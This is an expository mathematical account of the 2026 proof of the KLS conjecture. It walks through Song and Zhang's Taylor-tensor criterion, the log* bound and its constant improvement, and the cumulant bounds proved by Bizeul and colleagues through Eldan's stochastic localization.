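The drops p_i are squared means, and the hypothesis of the criterion concerns Taylor tensors of tilt averages. The link between them is the identity

F_(−Lu)(z) = z·F_(∇u)(z),

which holds for every smooth u of polynomial growth. Klartag's 2023 paper contains a version of it. To derive it, note that the tilted measure μ_z has the potential V(x) − z·x plus a constant, so its Laplace operator is L_z u = Lu + z·∇u. The integral of L_z u against μ_z is zero. Moving the term with ∇u to the other side gives the identity.

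Compare the Taylor series of the two sides. The factor z on the right means that a coefficient of degree d for ∇u contributes to a coefficient of degree d + 1 for −Lu. In degree 1,

T_1(−Lu) = ∫ ∇u dμ.

For u = h_i with i ≥ 2, the left side is α_i T_1(∇_0 h_(i−1)), and therefore

p_i = α_i² |T_1(∇_0 h_(i−1))|².

The drop at step i thus measures how strongly the preceding centred gradient correlates with linear functions.

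In higher degrees, the order of the indices matters. The tensor T_d(∇u) has d indices from differentiating in z, the Taylor indices, followed by the index of the gradient. On the left side of the identity, all d + 1 indices are Taylor indices, and T_(d+1)(−Lu) is symmetric in them. Let Sym_q T denote the average of a tensor T over all permutations of its first q indices. Then

T_(d+1)(−Lu) = Sym_(d+1) T_d(∇u).

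Subtracting a constant from ∇u changes only the coefficient of degree 0, so ∇_0 u may replace ∇u. With u = h_(i+1) this becomes

Sym_(d+1) T_d(∇_0 h_(i+1)) = α_(i+1) T_(d+1)(∇_0 h_i).

Each step back in the sequence raises the degree by one and introduces a factor α. Since α² ≤ 2λ1, this factor is small when λ1 is small.

### The proof on the line

In one dimension every tensor has a single entry, so the averaging has no effect and the trade can be repeated all the way back to f:

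T_1(∇_0 h_i) = α_i T_2(∇_0 h_(i−1)) = … = α_i⋯α_2 T_i(∇_0 h_1).

The hypothesis bounds the last Taylor coefficient by R^i √λ1. For i + 1 ≤ N this gives

p_(i+1) ≤ (2λ1)^i · R^(2i) · λ1 = λ1(2λ1R²)^i.

Suppose that λ1R² ≤ 1/8. Then the drops after the first are at most λ1/4, λ1/16, λ1/64 and so on, which sum to at most λ1/3. Since R ≥ 1, the assumption also gives λ1 ≤ 1/8, so the first drop is at most λ1² ≤ λ1/8. The drops up to step N therefore total at most 0.46λ1, which contradicts the requirement that they exceed λ1/2. So λ1R² > 1/8, and C_P < 8R².

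The calculation also shows why the criterion needs bounds in high degrees. A centred gradient far along the sequence may correlate with linear functions even if f′ does not. The trades convert that correlation into a correlation between f′ and a polynomial of high degree. In the cut-off exponential, where the energy leaves only after many steps, this degree grows in proportion to T.

### Recovering a tensor from its symmetric part

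In n dimensions, the trade yields only Sym_2 T_1(∇_0 h_i), the average of T_1(∇_0 h_i) and the same tensor with its Taylor index and first gradient index swapped. This average can be zero even when the tensor is large, as it is for any antisymmetric matrix.

Further symmetry removes this possibility. Suppose that a tensor T_abc does not change when b and c trade places, and let P = Sym_2 T, so that P_abc = (T_abc + T_bac)/2. Then

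T_abc = P_abc + P_acb − P_bca,

as one can check by writing out the three terms. So P determines T completely, with a loss of at most a constant factor in the norm.

Bizeul and colleagues prove a version for any number of indices. Let T be symmetric in its first d indices and, separately, in the next 2d. Then

|T| ≤ 4^d |Sym_(2d) T|.

The proof counts subsets of the 3d positions. For a set F of d positions, let T_F be the tensor obtained by moving the first d indices of T to F and the next 2d to the remaining positions. This rearrangement does not change the norm. For a set E of 2d positions, the sum of T_F over all F inside E is a rearrangement of (2d choose d)·Sym_(2d) T. It is enough to show that

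Σ_E |Σ_(F⊂E) T_F|² ≥ Σ_F |T_F|².

When one expands the left side, the product ⟨T_F, T_F′⟩ appears once for every E that contains both F and F′. If the two sets share r positions, there are (d+r choose d) such E. Vandermonde's identity for binomial coefficients rewrites this number as the sum of (d choose s)(r choose s) over s from 0 to d. The left side is therefore also equal to

Σ_s (d choose s) Σ_(|S|=s) |Σ_(F⊃S) T_F|²,

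in which every term is non-negative. The part with s = d is exactly Σ_F |T_F|², since a set F of d positions that contains S must then equal S. This proves the inequality. There are as many sets E as sets F, so it gives |T| ≤ (2d choose d)|Sym_(2d) T|, and the binomial coefficient is at most 4^d.

### How far the gradients are from symmetric

To use this lemma on T_d(∇_0 h_i), the first 2d gradient indices would have to be interchangeable. They would be if h_i came from differentiating one function i − 1 times, but (−L)^(−1) spoils this. Differentiating Lu gives

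∂_i Lu = L∂_i u − Σ_j (∂_ij V)∂_j u,

so L and the gradient do not commute. When ∇²V is the same multiple of the identity everywhere, as for the standard Gaussian, the extra term only shifts the eigenvalues and the symmetry survives. In general it survives only approximately, and χ_i measures the error.

∇²h_i is a Hessian, so it is symmetric in its first two indices. By definition, α_(i+1)∇h_(i+1) lies within √χ_i of ∇²h_i. If we divide both tensors by α_(i+1) and subtract their means, we find that ∇_0 h_(i+1) lies within √(χ_i/λ1) of a tensor with the same symmetry. Exchanging the first two indices of ∇_0 h_(i+1) therefore changes it by at most 2√(χ_i/λ1).

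Indices further along are older. The index in position ℓ of ∇_0 h_i was in position ℓ − 1 one step earlier. If D is the change in ∇_0 h_(i−1) from exchanging positions ℓ − 1 and ℓ, then exchanging positions ℓ and ℓ + 1 changes ∇_0 h_i by α_i∇_0(−L)^(−1)D. The operator ∇_0(−L)^(−1) has norm at most 1/√λ1, and α_i is at most √(2λ1), so the norm of the change grows by at most √2 per step. One can trace the exchange back in this way until it concerns the first two indices of an earlier gradient. Any permutation of q positions is a product of at most q² exchanges of neighbours. Altogether, for 2 ≤ q ≤ i ≤ N,

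‖∇_0 h_i − Sym_q ∇_0 h_i‖² ≤ (C^q/λ1)(χ_(i−q+1) + … + χ_(i−1)),

with C universal.

For a single i this estimate may be weak, because one χ_j could be as large as λ1², which would make the error comparable to the whole energy. But the χ_j sum to at most λ1², so for a fixed q the errors at all steps sum to at most qC^q λ1, however large N is. The Bochner inequality gives this bound on the total. Without it, the asymmetric parts could accumulate over an unlimited number of steps, and the hypothesis on Taylor tensors would not limit the drops. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan instead keep their tensors symmetric at every step and handle the correction in their curvature estimate.

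### Why the degree doubles

Let T = T_d(∇_0 h_i), with 2d ≤ i ≤ N. Trading d times takes the degree from d to 2d:

Sym_(2d) T = α_i α_(i−1)⋯α_(i−d+1) T_(2d)(∇_0 h_(i−d)).

The square of the product of the α's is at most (2λ1)^d. To recover T, first replace ∇_0 h_i by its average over permutations of the first 2d indices. By the hypothesis, applied to each component of the difference, this changes T by at most R^d times the asymmetry just estimated. The symmetrized tensor satisfies the conditions of the recovery lemma. After enlarging C, the result is

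|T_d(∇_0 h_i)|² ≤ (Cλ1)^d |T_(2d)(∇_0 h_(i−d))|² + (C^d R^(2d)/λ1)(χ_(i−2d+1) + … + χ_(i−1)).

The proof doubles the degree at each step because raising it by one, as on the line, can lose too much. The same counting shows that when the degree goes from d to d + 1, recovering a tensor after a single trade loses a factor of at least √(d+1) in the worst case, no matter how many gradient indices are interchangeable. By degree D, the accumulated loss could be √(D!), which no fixed upper bound on λ1R² can offset. Doubling loses a factor of 4 at degree 1, 4² at degree 2, 4⁴ at degree 4, and so on. The product of these factors up to degree D is less than 4^D, and a sufficiently small λ1 compensates for it.

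Going directly from degree 1 to a very high degree D would avoid repeated recoveries, but it would require near-symmetry in about D indices from the start. The resulting error would carry a factor C^D, with no small power of λ1 to balance it. The doubling scheme requires symmetry in 2d indices only after earlier trades have produced a factor λ1^(d−1).

### Adding up the drops

The last part of the proof adds the doubling estimate over the sequence. For each d, let

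G_d = Σ_(i=1)^(N−d) |T_d(∇_0 h_i)|²,

with G_d = 0 if d ≥ N. The formula for p_i and the bound α_i² ≤ 2λ1 give

p_1 + … + p_N ≤ λ1² + 2λ1G_1,

where the term λ1² accounts for the first drop. This is the only use of the assumption on the covariance. It remains to bound G_1.

The doubling estimate needs at least 2d gradient indices, so it does not cover the steps with i < 2d. For those, the hypothesis alone gives |T_d(∇_0 h_i)|² ≤ R^(2d)v_(i+1) ≤ λ1R^(2d), and there are at most 2d − 1 of them. Summing the doubling estimate over the other steps, each χ_j appears at most 2d times. Since the χ_j add up to at most λ1²,

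G_d ≤ (Cλ1)^d G_(2d) + 4d C^d λ1 R^(2d).

Both kinds of error are now proportional to λ1, with no dependence on N.

Assume, for contradiction, that

λ1R² ≤ 1/(100C²).

Multiplying the previous inequality by (Cλ1)^(d−1) gives

(Cλ1)^(d−1) G_d ≤ (Cλ1)^(2d−1) G_(2d) + 4d/100^d.

The first term on the right is the left side with 2d in place of d. One can therefore apply the inequality for d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and substitute each into the one before. The process ends when d reaches N, because G_d is then zero. What remains is

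G_1 ≤ 4/100 + 8/100² + 16/100⁴ + 32/100⁸ + …

The terms are 0.04, 0.0008, 0.00000016 and then much smaller numbers. Their sum is about 0.0408, which is below 1/20.

Since R and C are at least 1, the assumption also implies λ1 ≤ 1/100. The drops therefore satisfy

p_1 + … + p_N ≤ λ1² + 2λ1G_1 < λ1(1/100 + 1/10) = 0.11λ1.

By the choice of N they add up to more than 0.5λ1. The assumption must be false, so λ1R² > 1/(100C²), and

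C_P(μ) < 100C²R².

Bizeul and colleagues do not compute C. By a rough calculation, the estimates allow C = 3200, which gives a bound of about 10⁹R², far above Li and Zadik's 4R².

The argument uses the hypothesis only when d is a power of two, so the bounds |T_d f| ≤ R^d ‖f‖ for d = 1, 2, 4, 8, … are enough. The converse to the criterion then gives bounds of the same form, with a larger R, in all other degrees.

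## 1 to 4 October 2026: from an almost constant bound to a constant one

The first version of Song and Zhang's paper contained the criterion but not yet a constant bound. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan quote its Theorem 7.1 as

ψ_n ≤ C · 4^(log*(n+2)),

where log* is a function that grows extremely slowly. In terms of the Poincaré constant, Bizeul and colleagues give the result as C_P ≤ C · 16^(log* n). Three days later, Song and Zhang posted a second version, which proves ψ_n ≤ C.

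### The function log*

The function log* x is the number of times the natural logarithm must be applied, starting from x, to get a result of at most 1. For n = 10^80, the successive values are about 184, 5.22, 1.65 and 0.50, so log* n = 4. The function first exceeds 3 at about 3.8 million, and 4 at a number with more than 1.6 million digits.

For very large n, 4^(log* n) is smaller than any fixed number of nested logarithms. Let L be the result of taking k logarithms of n. Then log* n = k + log* L, and hence

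4^(log* n) = 4^k · 4^(log* L).

With k fixed, the first factor does not change as n grows, and the second becomes negligible compared with L.

In dimensions of practical size, though, the bound is weaker than the one Letwin proved in July. At n = 10^80, the October factor 4^(log* n) is 256, while Letwin's (log n)^(1/4) is about 3.7. For the Poincaré constant, the corresponding numbers are 65,536 and 13.6. If the constants C in the two bounds were equal, the October bound would be smaller only when n has more than about 480 billion digits.

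### What a round gains and costs

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe the first version as an iteration of curvature bounds. The form of the final bound indicates how such an iteration behaves. Write B(n) = 4^(log* n). For n > 1, taking one logarithm lowers log* by 1, so

B(n) = 4 · B(log n).

An argument gives exactly this bound if each round replaces n with log n and loses a factor of 4 in ψ_n. Since C_P is of order ψ_n², each round loses a factor of 16 in C_P. For n = 10^80, the rounds would go as follows.

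| Round | Before | After | Total factor in ψ_n | Total factor in C_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^80 | 184 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 184 | 5.22 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 1.65 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 256 | 65,536 |

The first round removes nearly all of the dependence on the dimension, and the last one achieves almost nothing for the same price.

Reducing the factor lost in each round would not be enough to prove the conjecture. If each round multiplies the bound by a fixed q > 1, however close to 1, the result is q^(log* n), which still tends to infinity. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mention that their earlier argument gave a bound for ψ_n that grows like the fourth root of log* n. Such a bound results if each round adds a constant to ψ_n⁴ instead of multiplying ψ_n. The fourth root is only 1.4 at n = 10^80, but it also tends to infinity. A constant bound requires either losses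 with a finite total over all rounds or an argument that does not need the rounds.

### How curvature limits the number of degrees

According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, the first version combines variance estimates for higher-degree polynomials, a spectral curvature comparison and stochastic localization. The estimates in the proof of the criterion show how such ingredients can work together, although the calculation below might not follow the order of Song and Zhang's argument.

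The criterion assumes |T_d f| ≤ R^d ‖f‖ in every degree d. Suppose that this is known only for d = 1, 2, 4, …, D, where D is a power of two, but that ∇²V ≥ a·Id for some a between 0 and 1. As before, the covariance is at most the identity. If λ1R² is above the small threshold in the criterion's proof, then C_P ≤ CR² already. Otherwise the doubling estimate applies, and repeating it from degree 1 up to degree D gives

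G_1 ≤ (Cλ1)^(D−1) G_D + 0.041.

The drops in energy up to step N add up to more than λ1/2, so G_1 is above 0.24. The term with G_D is therefore at least 0.19.

The full proof continues doubling until the degree passes N, where G_D is zero. Here the curvature a provides a bound on G_D instead, through the inequality N ≤ 2λ1/a, which the full proof does not need. Each term of G_D is at most λ1R^(2D), and hence

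G_D ≤ 2λ1²R^(2D)/a.

Inserting this into the previous inequality gives a lower bound for λ1^(D+1). Taking the root of order D + 1 and using C_P = 1/λ1, one finds, with a larger C,

C_P ≤ C · R^(2D/(D+1)) · a^(−1/(D+1)).

For D = 1 and R = 1, this is Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality, up to the constant. Each additional degree weakens the dependence on a.

Stochastic localization supplies the curvature, as in Klartag's 2023 proof. At a time t of order 1/log n, the localized measure p_t has curvature t, its covariance is still bounded on average, and C_P(μ) ≤ C · E C_P(p_t). Suppose that the Taylor bounds up to degree D hold, with the same R, for all centred log-concave measures with covariance at most the identity. Rescaling p_t to satisfy the covariance condition and applying the inequality to it then gives

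C_P(μ) ≤ C · R² · (log n)^(1/(D+1))

for every isotropic log-concave μ. The table shows the last factor for several values of D.

| D | Factor in the bound for C_P | Its value at n = 10^80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (log n)^(1/2) | 13.6 |
| 2 | (log n)^(1/3) | 5.7 |
| 4 | (log n)^(1/5) | 2.8 |
| 8 | (log n)^(1/9) | 1.8 |

The first row has the same power of log n as the July bound. The second row needs no further moment estimates, because Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms gives c_2² ≤ 2. The tools available in July, combined with the criterion's proof, therefore already give C_P ≤ C(log n)^(1/3), or ψ_n ≤ C(log n)^(1/6).

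Once D is at least log log n, the factor is below e. After localization, the criterion's hypothesis therefore only has to hold up to a degree of about log log n, which is 5.2 for n = 10^80. But R has to stay bounded as that degree grows.

The Poincaré inequality alone cannot provide such bounds. Let P be the largest C_P among isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n. The recursion c_d² ≤ C_P c_(d−1)² turns c_2² ≤ 2 into c_4² ≤ 2P², so in degree 4 one can take R to be of order P^(1/4). For D = 4 the factor R^(8/5) is then of order P^(2/5), and the argument gives

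P ≤ C · P^(2/5) · (log n)^(1/5).

Solving for P gives C(log n)^(1/3), the same bound as degree 2. The extra degrees do not improve the bound when their own bounds come from P. A better bound requires information about higher moments that does not involve the Poincaré constant.

### The second version

The second version, dated 4 October, is 140 pages long. Its two main theorems are that ψ_n ≤ C and that C_P(μ) ≤ C′ for every isotropic log-concave measure μ, where C and C′ are universal constants. Each theorem implies the other by the inequalities of Cheeger, Buser and Ledoux.

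Klartag and Lehec identify a bound on cumulants of every order as the ingredient that this proof shares with the two other October proofs of the general conjecture. Let κ_m(θ) be the tensor of order m − 1 obtained by fixing one index of the cumulant tensor κ_m along a unit vector θ. The three papers prove, in different forms, that

|κ_m(θ)| ≤ (Cm)^m for every m ≥ 2

and every isotropic log-concave measure, and use these estimates to bound C_P. For m = 3, the largest possible value of the left side is the third-moment constant τ_n.

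Growth of this order is unavoidable. The m-th cumulant of a centred exponential variable is (m−1)!. For a vector of n independent such variables, κ_m has non-zero entries only where all its indices agree, so κ_m(θ) has diagonal entries (m−1)!·θ_i and zeros elsewhere. Since θ is a unit vector, |κ_m(θ)| = (m−1)! in every dimension and direction.

This growth is also slow enough for the criterion. For the linear function f(x) = θ·x, the Taylor tensors are cumulants divided by a factorial:

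T_d f = κ_(d+1)(θ)/d!.

By Stirling's formula, (C(d+1))^(d+1)/d! is at most R^d for some universal constant R. The cumulant bound therefore implies the hypothesis of the criterion for linear functions, in every degree.

The criterion requires the same estimate for every square-integrable f, which means bounding mixed cumulants of f(X) and the coordinates of X. If one universal R works for all these functions and all degrees, the argument does not have to stop at a largest degree D. It then needs no lower bound on the curvature and avoids the powers of log n that come with such a bound. Bizeul and colleagues complete the proof this way in their own paper. Li and Zadik describe Song and Zhang's use of the mixed-cumulant bounds as recursive, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's as more direct.

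### Announcement and reception

Microsoft Research announced the proof on 21 October in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026). Zhang, who wrote the announcement, is a senior researcher in the company's Machine Learning and Optimization group and one of the two researchers behind the proof. By then, specialists had worked through part of the argument, with Bizeul and colleagues writing out a full proof of the criterion. In November, Klartag and Lehec described the conjecture as resolved and listed the second version among the three papers that resolved it, as did Li and Zadik.

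## 4 October 2026: bounding cumulants of every order

Song and Zhang's criterion reduces the KLS conjecture to the Taylor bounds |T_d f| ≤ R^d ‖f‖, with the same R for all degrees and all isotropic log-concave measures. Bizeul and colleagues proved such bounds by their own method and posted their paper on 4 October 2026, the same day Song and Zhang posted their second version. They took the criterion from Song and Zhang's paper, which they cite under the title of its first version, *An O(4^(log∗ n)) bound for the KLS constant*. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call the two results concurrent with their own.

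The argument for the Taylor bounds has two parts. The first bounds the cumulants of every isotropic log-concave measure, which gives the Taylor bounds for linear functions. The second extends them to all square-integrable functions by applying the first part in a higher dimension.

### The cumulant theorem

The cumulant tensor κ_m is the m-th derivative at zero of Λ(z) = log ∫e^(z·x) dμ. The first three are the mean, the covariance matrix and the array of third centred moments. From order 4 on, cumulants differ from moments. For an isotropic X, the entries of κ_4 are

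E X_iX_jX_kX_l − δ_ijδ_kl − δ_ikδ_jl − δ_ilδ_jk,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The subtracted terms are the fourth moments of a standard Gaussian. For a Gaussian measure Λ is quadratic, so every cumulant beyond the second vanishes.

One can regard κ_m as a function κ_m(h_1, …, h_m) of m vectors that is linear in each. Inserting a vector u in the first slot leaves a tensor κ_m(u) of order m − 1. The theorem provides a universal constant K for which

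|κ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1) ((m−1)!)²

for every isotropic log-concave μ, every unit vector u and every m ≥ 2. For m = 2 the left side is |u|² = 1. For m = 3 its largest value is τ_n², which is at most 8 by the theorem of July 2026. The bounds from order 4 on are new.

The factorial matches the cumulants of a centred exponential variable. Its Laplace transform is e^(−z)/(1 − z), whose logarithm is

−z − log(1 − z) = z²/2 + z³/3 + z⁴/4 + …

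The coefficient of z^m is 1/m, so κ_m = m!/m = (m−1)!, and only the factor K^(m−1) in the theorem leaves room for improvement.

A bound of this type is routine along a single direction. The variable u·X is log-concave with variance 1, so its tails decay exponentially at a universal rate. Its log-Laplace transform is therefore analytic and bounded on a complex disc of universal radius, and Cauchy's estimate gives |κ_m(u, …, u)| ≤ C^m m!. But the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of κ_m(u) is the sum of the squares of n^(m−1) entries, a billion of them for m = 4 in dimension 1,000, and bounding each one separately would introduce a power of n. The Poincaré inequality bounds the whole sum at once, but only in terms of C_P, which the proof is meant to bound.

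### Eldan's original process

The proof runs stochastic localization in the form that Eldan first gave it. In Lee and Vempala's simpler version, each step multiplies the density by 1 + (x − a_t)·dB_t, where a_t is the current mean. Eldan's process uses the factor

1 + A_t^(−1/2)(x − a_t)·dB_t,

where A_t is the current covariance matrix. The vector A_t^(−1/2)(x − a_t) is the position of x in coordinates that make the current measure μ_t isotropic. At every moment the process therefore acts on μ_t just as it acts at time 0 on an isotropic measure. Eldan shows that one can stop at any time, rescale to isotropic position and restart without changing the process.

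The product of these factors is Gaussian, proportional to exp(c_t·x − ½ Q_t x·x). The vector c_t is random, and the matrix Q_t starts at zero and grows at the rate A_t^(−1). Since Q_t has no negative eigenvalues, μ_t stays log-concave. Bizeul and colleagues first reduce the theorem to measures with compact support, so that all moments of μ_t remain bounded.

The mean moves according to da_t = A_t^(1/2) dB_t. The covariance equation again has a noise term made of third moments, but its drift is −A_t dt, whereas the simpler process has −A_t² dt. The noise averages to zero, so the mean of A_t solves a linear equation. When μ is isotropic,

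mean of A_t = e^(−t) Id.

With the drift −A_t², the mean of A_t would depend on the mean of A_t², for which there is no closed equation.

For a standard Gaussian, Eldan computes A_t = e^(−t) Id and Q_t = (e^t − 1) Id. The simpler process has covariance (1/(1 + s)) Id at time s, so for this measure the two processes differ only by the time change s = e^t − 1. In general, no time change turns one into the other, because A_t^(−1) speeds up the process by different amounts in different directions. The time change matters even for the Gaussian, because the cumulant proof integrates over all times, and the integral of e^(−t) is 1 while that of 1/(1 + s) is infinite.

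Earlier uses of localization lost a logarithmic factor because they had to control the largest eigenvalue of A_t. Eldan proved, for instance, that ‖A_t‖ stays below Cτ_n²(log n)e^(−ct) at all times, except with probability at most n^(−10). The cumulant proof needs the covariance only in the direction u, where the mean of A_t u·u is exactly e^(−t) in every dimension.

### How the cumulants move

Let Λ_t be the logarithm of the Laplace transform of μ_t, and let v(z) = ∇Λ_t(z) − a_t. Applying the rule for dμ_t to the function e^(z·x) and then using Itô's formula for the logarithm gives

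dΛ_t(z) = A_t^(−1/2) v(z)·dB_t − ½ v(z)·A_t^(−1)v(z) dt.

At z = 0 the vector v is zero. Its first derivative there is A_t, and its higher derivatives are the cumulants of μ_t from order 3 on. Differentiating the equation m times at z = 0 yields, for m ≥ 3,

dκ_m = κ_(m+1)(·, …, ·, A_t^(−1/2) dB_t) − (m κ_m + L_m) dt.

The noise term contains κ_(m+1) because v is already a first derivative of Λ_t. In the drift, the product rule splits m derivatives between two copies of v. If one copy is differentiated once, it becomes A_t, which cancels A_t^(−1) and leaves κ_m. There are 2m such terms, and with the factor ½ they add up to m κ_m. If either copy is not differentiated, the term vanishes.

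The remaining terms make up L_m. Each is a product of two cumulants with orders between 3 and m − 1, joined along one index through A_t^(−1). In one dimension,

L_4 = 3κ_3²/A_t and L_5 = 10κ_3κ_4/A_t.

For m = 3, no terms remain because three derivatives cannot be split into two groups of at least two each, so L_3 = 0.

### An energy for each order

The noise in κ_m is the next cumulant, κ_(m+1). This helps an induction on m, because the final size of a quantity limits the total noise that went into it. The simplest example is the number u·a_t. It starts at 0 and its distribution approaches that of u·X as t grows, so its variance rises from 0 to 1. The noise adds variance at the rate A_t u·u, so the mean of A_t u·u must integrate to 1 over all times, which agrees with the integral of e^(−t). Similarly, a bound on κ_m should limit κ_(m+1) on average over time.

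To make this precise, fix a unit vector u and let ν_t be the measure μ_t after recentring and rescaling by A_t^(−1/2), so that ν_t is isotropic. The energy of order m is

E_m(t) = |κ_m(A_t^(1/2)u)|², with the cumulant tensor of ν_t.

Equivalently, one takes the cumulant tensor of μ_t, inserts u in the first slot, and applies A_t^(−1/2) to each of the other m − 1 slots before computing the norm. At time 0 this is |κ_m(u)|² for the original measure, the quantity the theorem bounds.

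The energy decays because u is not rescaled. Suppose that |κ_m(v)|² ≤ b|v|² for all vectors v and all isotropic log-concave measures. This bound applies to ν_t, so E_m(t) ≤ b A_t u·u, and the mean of E_m(t) is at most b e^(−t). If u were rescaled as well, the same argument would give only the constant bound b, whose integral over all times is infinite.

Let I_m be the integral of the mean of E_m(t) over all t ≥ 0. Since E_2(t) = A_t u·u, we have I_2 = 1. The third-moment bound τ_n² ≤ 8 gives E_3(t) ≤ 8 A_t u·u, and therefore

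I_3 ≤ 8.

### The drift inequality

The central estimate bounds the expected growth rate of E_m from below. For every m ≥ 3,

drift of E_m ≥ ½ E_(m+1) − Cm² E_m − 2⟨κ_m(u), L_m(u)⟩_t,

where ⟨·,·⟩_t is the inner product that belongs to the rescaled norm. To derive it, fix a time and choose coordinates in which A_t is the identity. Let T = κ_m(u). Write W_i for the coefficient of the i-th coordinate of dB_t in dT, and H_i for its coefficient in dA_t. The sum of the |W_i|² is E_(m+1). The energy E_m is quadratic in T and also contains m − 1 copies of A_t^(−1), one for each slot of T. Itô's formula then produces the following contributions.

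- The squared noise of T adds E_(m+1).
- The drift of T adds −2mE_m and the cross term −2⟨T, L_m(u)⟩. The drift of A_t shrinks the covariance, which enlarges the m − 1 inverses and adds (m − 1)E_m. Apart from the cross term, the total is −(m + 1)E_m.
- The squared noise of A_t adds terms that are never negative, and the proof drops them.
- The noise of T and the noise of A_t come from the same Brownian motion, so they interact. This adds −2Σ_i⟨W_i, S_iT⟩, where S_iT is the sum of the m − 1 tensors obtained by applying H_i to one slot of T.

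The interaction could cancel the gain from E_(m+1). Its absolute value is at most half of E_(m+1) plus 2Σ_i|S_iT|², because 2|⟨W, S⟩| ≤ ½|W|² + 2|S|².

The third-moment bound enters a second time in estimating this last sum. The H_i consist of third cumulants, so for a unit vector v

Σ_i |H_i v|² = |κ_3(v)|² ≤ 8.

Applying the H_i to one fixed slot of T therefore gives tensors whose squared norms add up to at most 8|T|². There are m − 1 slots, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ_i|S_iT|² ≤ 8(m − 1)²E_m. The coefficient of −E_m is then

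m + 1 + 16(m − 1)²,

which is below 16m². Bizeul and colleagues leave C unspecified, but C = 16 is enough. Any other universal bound on third moments would serve as well, such as τ_n² ≤ 16, the value that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan attribute to Bizeul's paper on convex bodies.

The inequality is loose. For the centred exponential on the line at time 0, E_3 = 4 and E_4 = 36. Itô's formula gives E_3 a drift of exactly −28, while the inequality, with its coefficient of 68 for m = 3, gives only the lower bound 18 − 272 = −254.

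No such inequality holds at m = 2. The energy E_2 = A_t u·u is linear in A_t, so its drift contains no squared noise and hence no E_3. The induction cannot produce the third-moment bound from the covariance, so it has to start from the July 2026 theorem.

### From order three to order four

Now take means in the drift inequality and integrate over all times. Because I_m is finite, the mean of E_m(t) comes arbitrarily close to zero at late times, so the boundary term there drops out. Let J_m be the integral of the mean of |L_m(u)|_t², the squared norm of L_m(u) after the same rescaling of slots. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

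E_m(0) + ½ I_(m+1) ≤ Cm² I_m + 2√(I_m J_m).

Both terms on the left are non-negative, so the right side bounds each of them. The bound on E_m(0) is the theorem at order m. It holds because, apart from the cross term, the mean of E_m shrinks at a relative rate of at most Cm², so a large starting value would make I_m large. The next step uses the bound on I_(m+1).

For m = 3 the cross term vanishes. With the coefficient 68 and I_3 ≤ 8,

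|κ_3(u)|² + ½ I_4 ≤ 68 · 8 = 544.

As a bound on κ_3(u), this is far worse than the bound of 8 used to derive it, but it also shows that I_4 ≤ 1,088, the first information about fourth cumulants.

For m = 4 the coefficient is 149, and L_4(u) has three terms. In coordinates with A_t = Id, each has the form

κ_3(u, h_2, ·) · κ_3(h_3, h_4, ·),

with h_2, h_3 and h_4 in some order. For a fixed h_2 the first factor is a vector z. Letting h_3 and h_4 run over a basis and adding up the squares gives |κ_3(z)|², which is at most 8|z|². Adding up |z|² as h_2 runs over the basis gives E_3. Each term thus has squared norm at most 8E_3, the sum of the three has squared norm at most 72E_3, and J_4 ≤ 72 · 8 = 576. Therefore

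|κ_4(u)|² + ½ I_5 ≤ 149 · 1,088 + 2√(1,088 · 576) ≈ 163,700.

So |κ_4(u)| is at most 405 for every isotropic log-concave measure in every dimension. For a product of exponentials it is 6. The cross term accounts for only about one per cent of the right side, but it contains more terms as m grows.

The estimate of L_4 also shows why the theorem fixes one index and allows any unit vector u there. A bound like |κ_3(z)|² ≤ 8|z|² applies to any vector z the other cumulant produces. A bound on the norm of the full tensor would be useless here, since |κ_3|² is 4n for a product of exponentials.

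### Closing the induction

For general m, set

b_m = K^(m−1) ((m−1)!)².

The claim to prove by induction is

E_m(0) + ½ I_(m+1) ≤ b_m

for all compactly supported isotropic log-concave measures and all unit vectors u. At m = 2 the left side is at most 1 + 4, so K ≥ 5 suffices. Suppose that the claim holds for all orders r below m. Then every such measure satisfies |κ_r(v)|² ≤ b_r|v|², and also I_(r+1) ≤ 2b_r. In particular I_m ≤ 2b_(m−1).

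The terms of L_m(u) correspond to the ways of dividing the m slots into two groups. Let a be the size of the group that contains u, where 2 ≤ a ≤ m − 2. The term joins a cumulant of order a + 1, which contains u, to one of order m − a + 1. As in the case m = 4, its squared norm is at most

b_(m−a+1) E_(a+1)(t),

and the integral of its mean is at most 2b_a b_(m−a+1). The number of terms with a given a is the binomial coefficient (m−1 choose a−1), since one has to choose the a − 1 slots that accompany u. By the triangle inequality,

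√J_m ≤ √2 Σ_a (m−1 choose a−1) √(b_a b_(m−a+1)).

The choice of b_m makes all the summands equal. The square roots contribute K^((m−1)/2) (a−1)! (m−a)!, and the two factorials cancel the denominator of the binomial coefficient, so each summand equals K^((m−1)/2) (m−1)! = √b_m. The table shows the case m = 6, leaving out the powers of K.

| a | Cumulants joined | Number of terms | (a−1)! (6−a)! | Product |
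|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | κ_3 and κ_5 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 3 | κ_4 and κ_4 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 4 | κ_5 and κ_3 | 10 | 12 | 120 |

There are m − 3 possible values of a, so √J_m ≤ √2 (m − 3)√b_m. Inserting this and I_m ≤ 2b_(m−1) into the integrated inequality gives

E_m(0) + ½ I_(m+1) ≤ 2Cm² b_(m−1) + 4(m − 3)√(b_(m−1) b_m).

Since b_m = K(m − 1)² b_(m−1), the right side equals b_m times

(2C/K) · m²/(m − 1)² + (4/√K) · (m − 3)/(m − 1).

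For m ≥ 3 the fraction m²/(m − 1)² is at most 9/4, so the first term is at most 1/2 when K ≥ 9C. The second term is below 1/2 when K ≥ 64. If K is the largest of 5, 9C and 64, the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim at order m. An approximation then extends the theorem to measures without compact support.

The coefficient Cm² in the drift inequality matches the growth of b_m, which increases by a factor of K(m − 1)² at each step. The induction could not allow much faster growth in m, because a coefficient of order m³ would give cumulant bounds of order (m!)^(3/2), which are too weak for the criterion.

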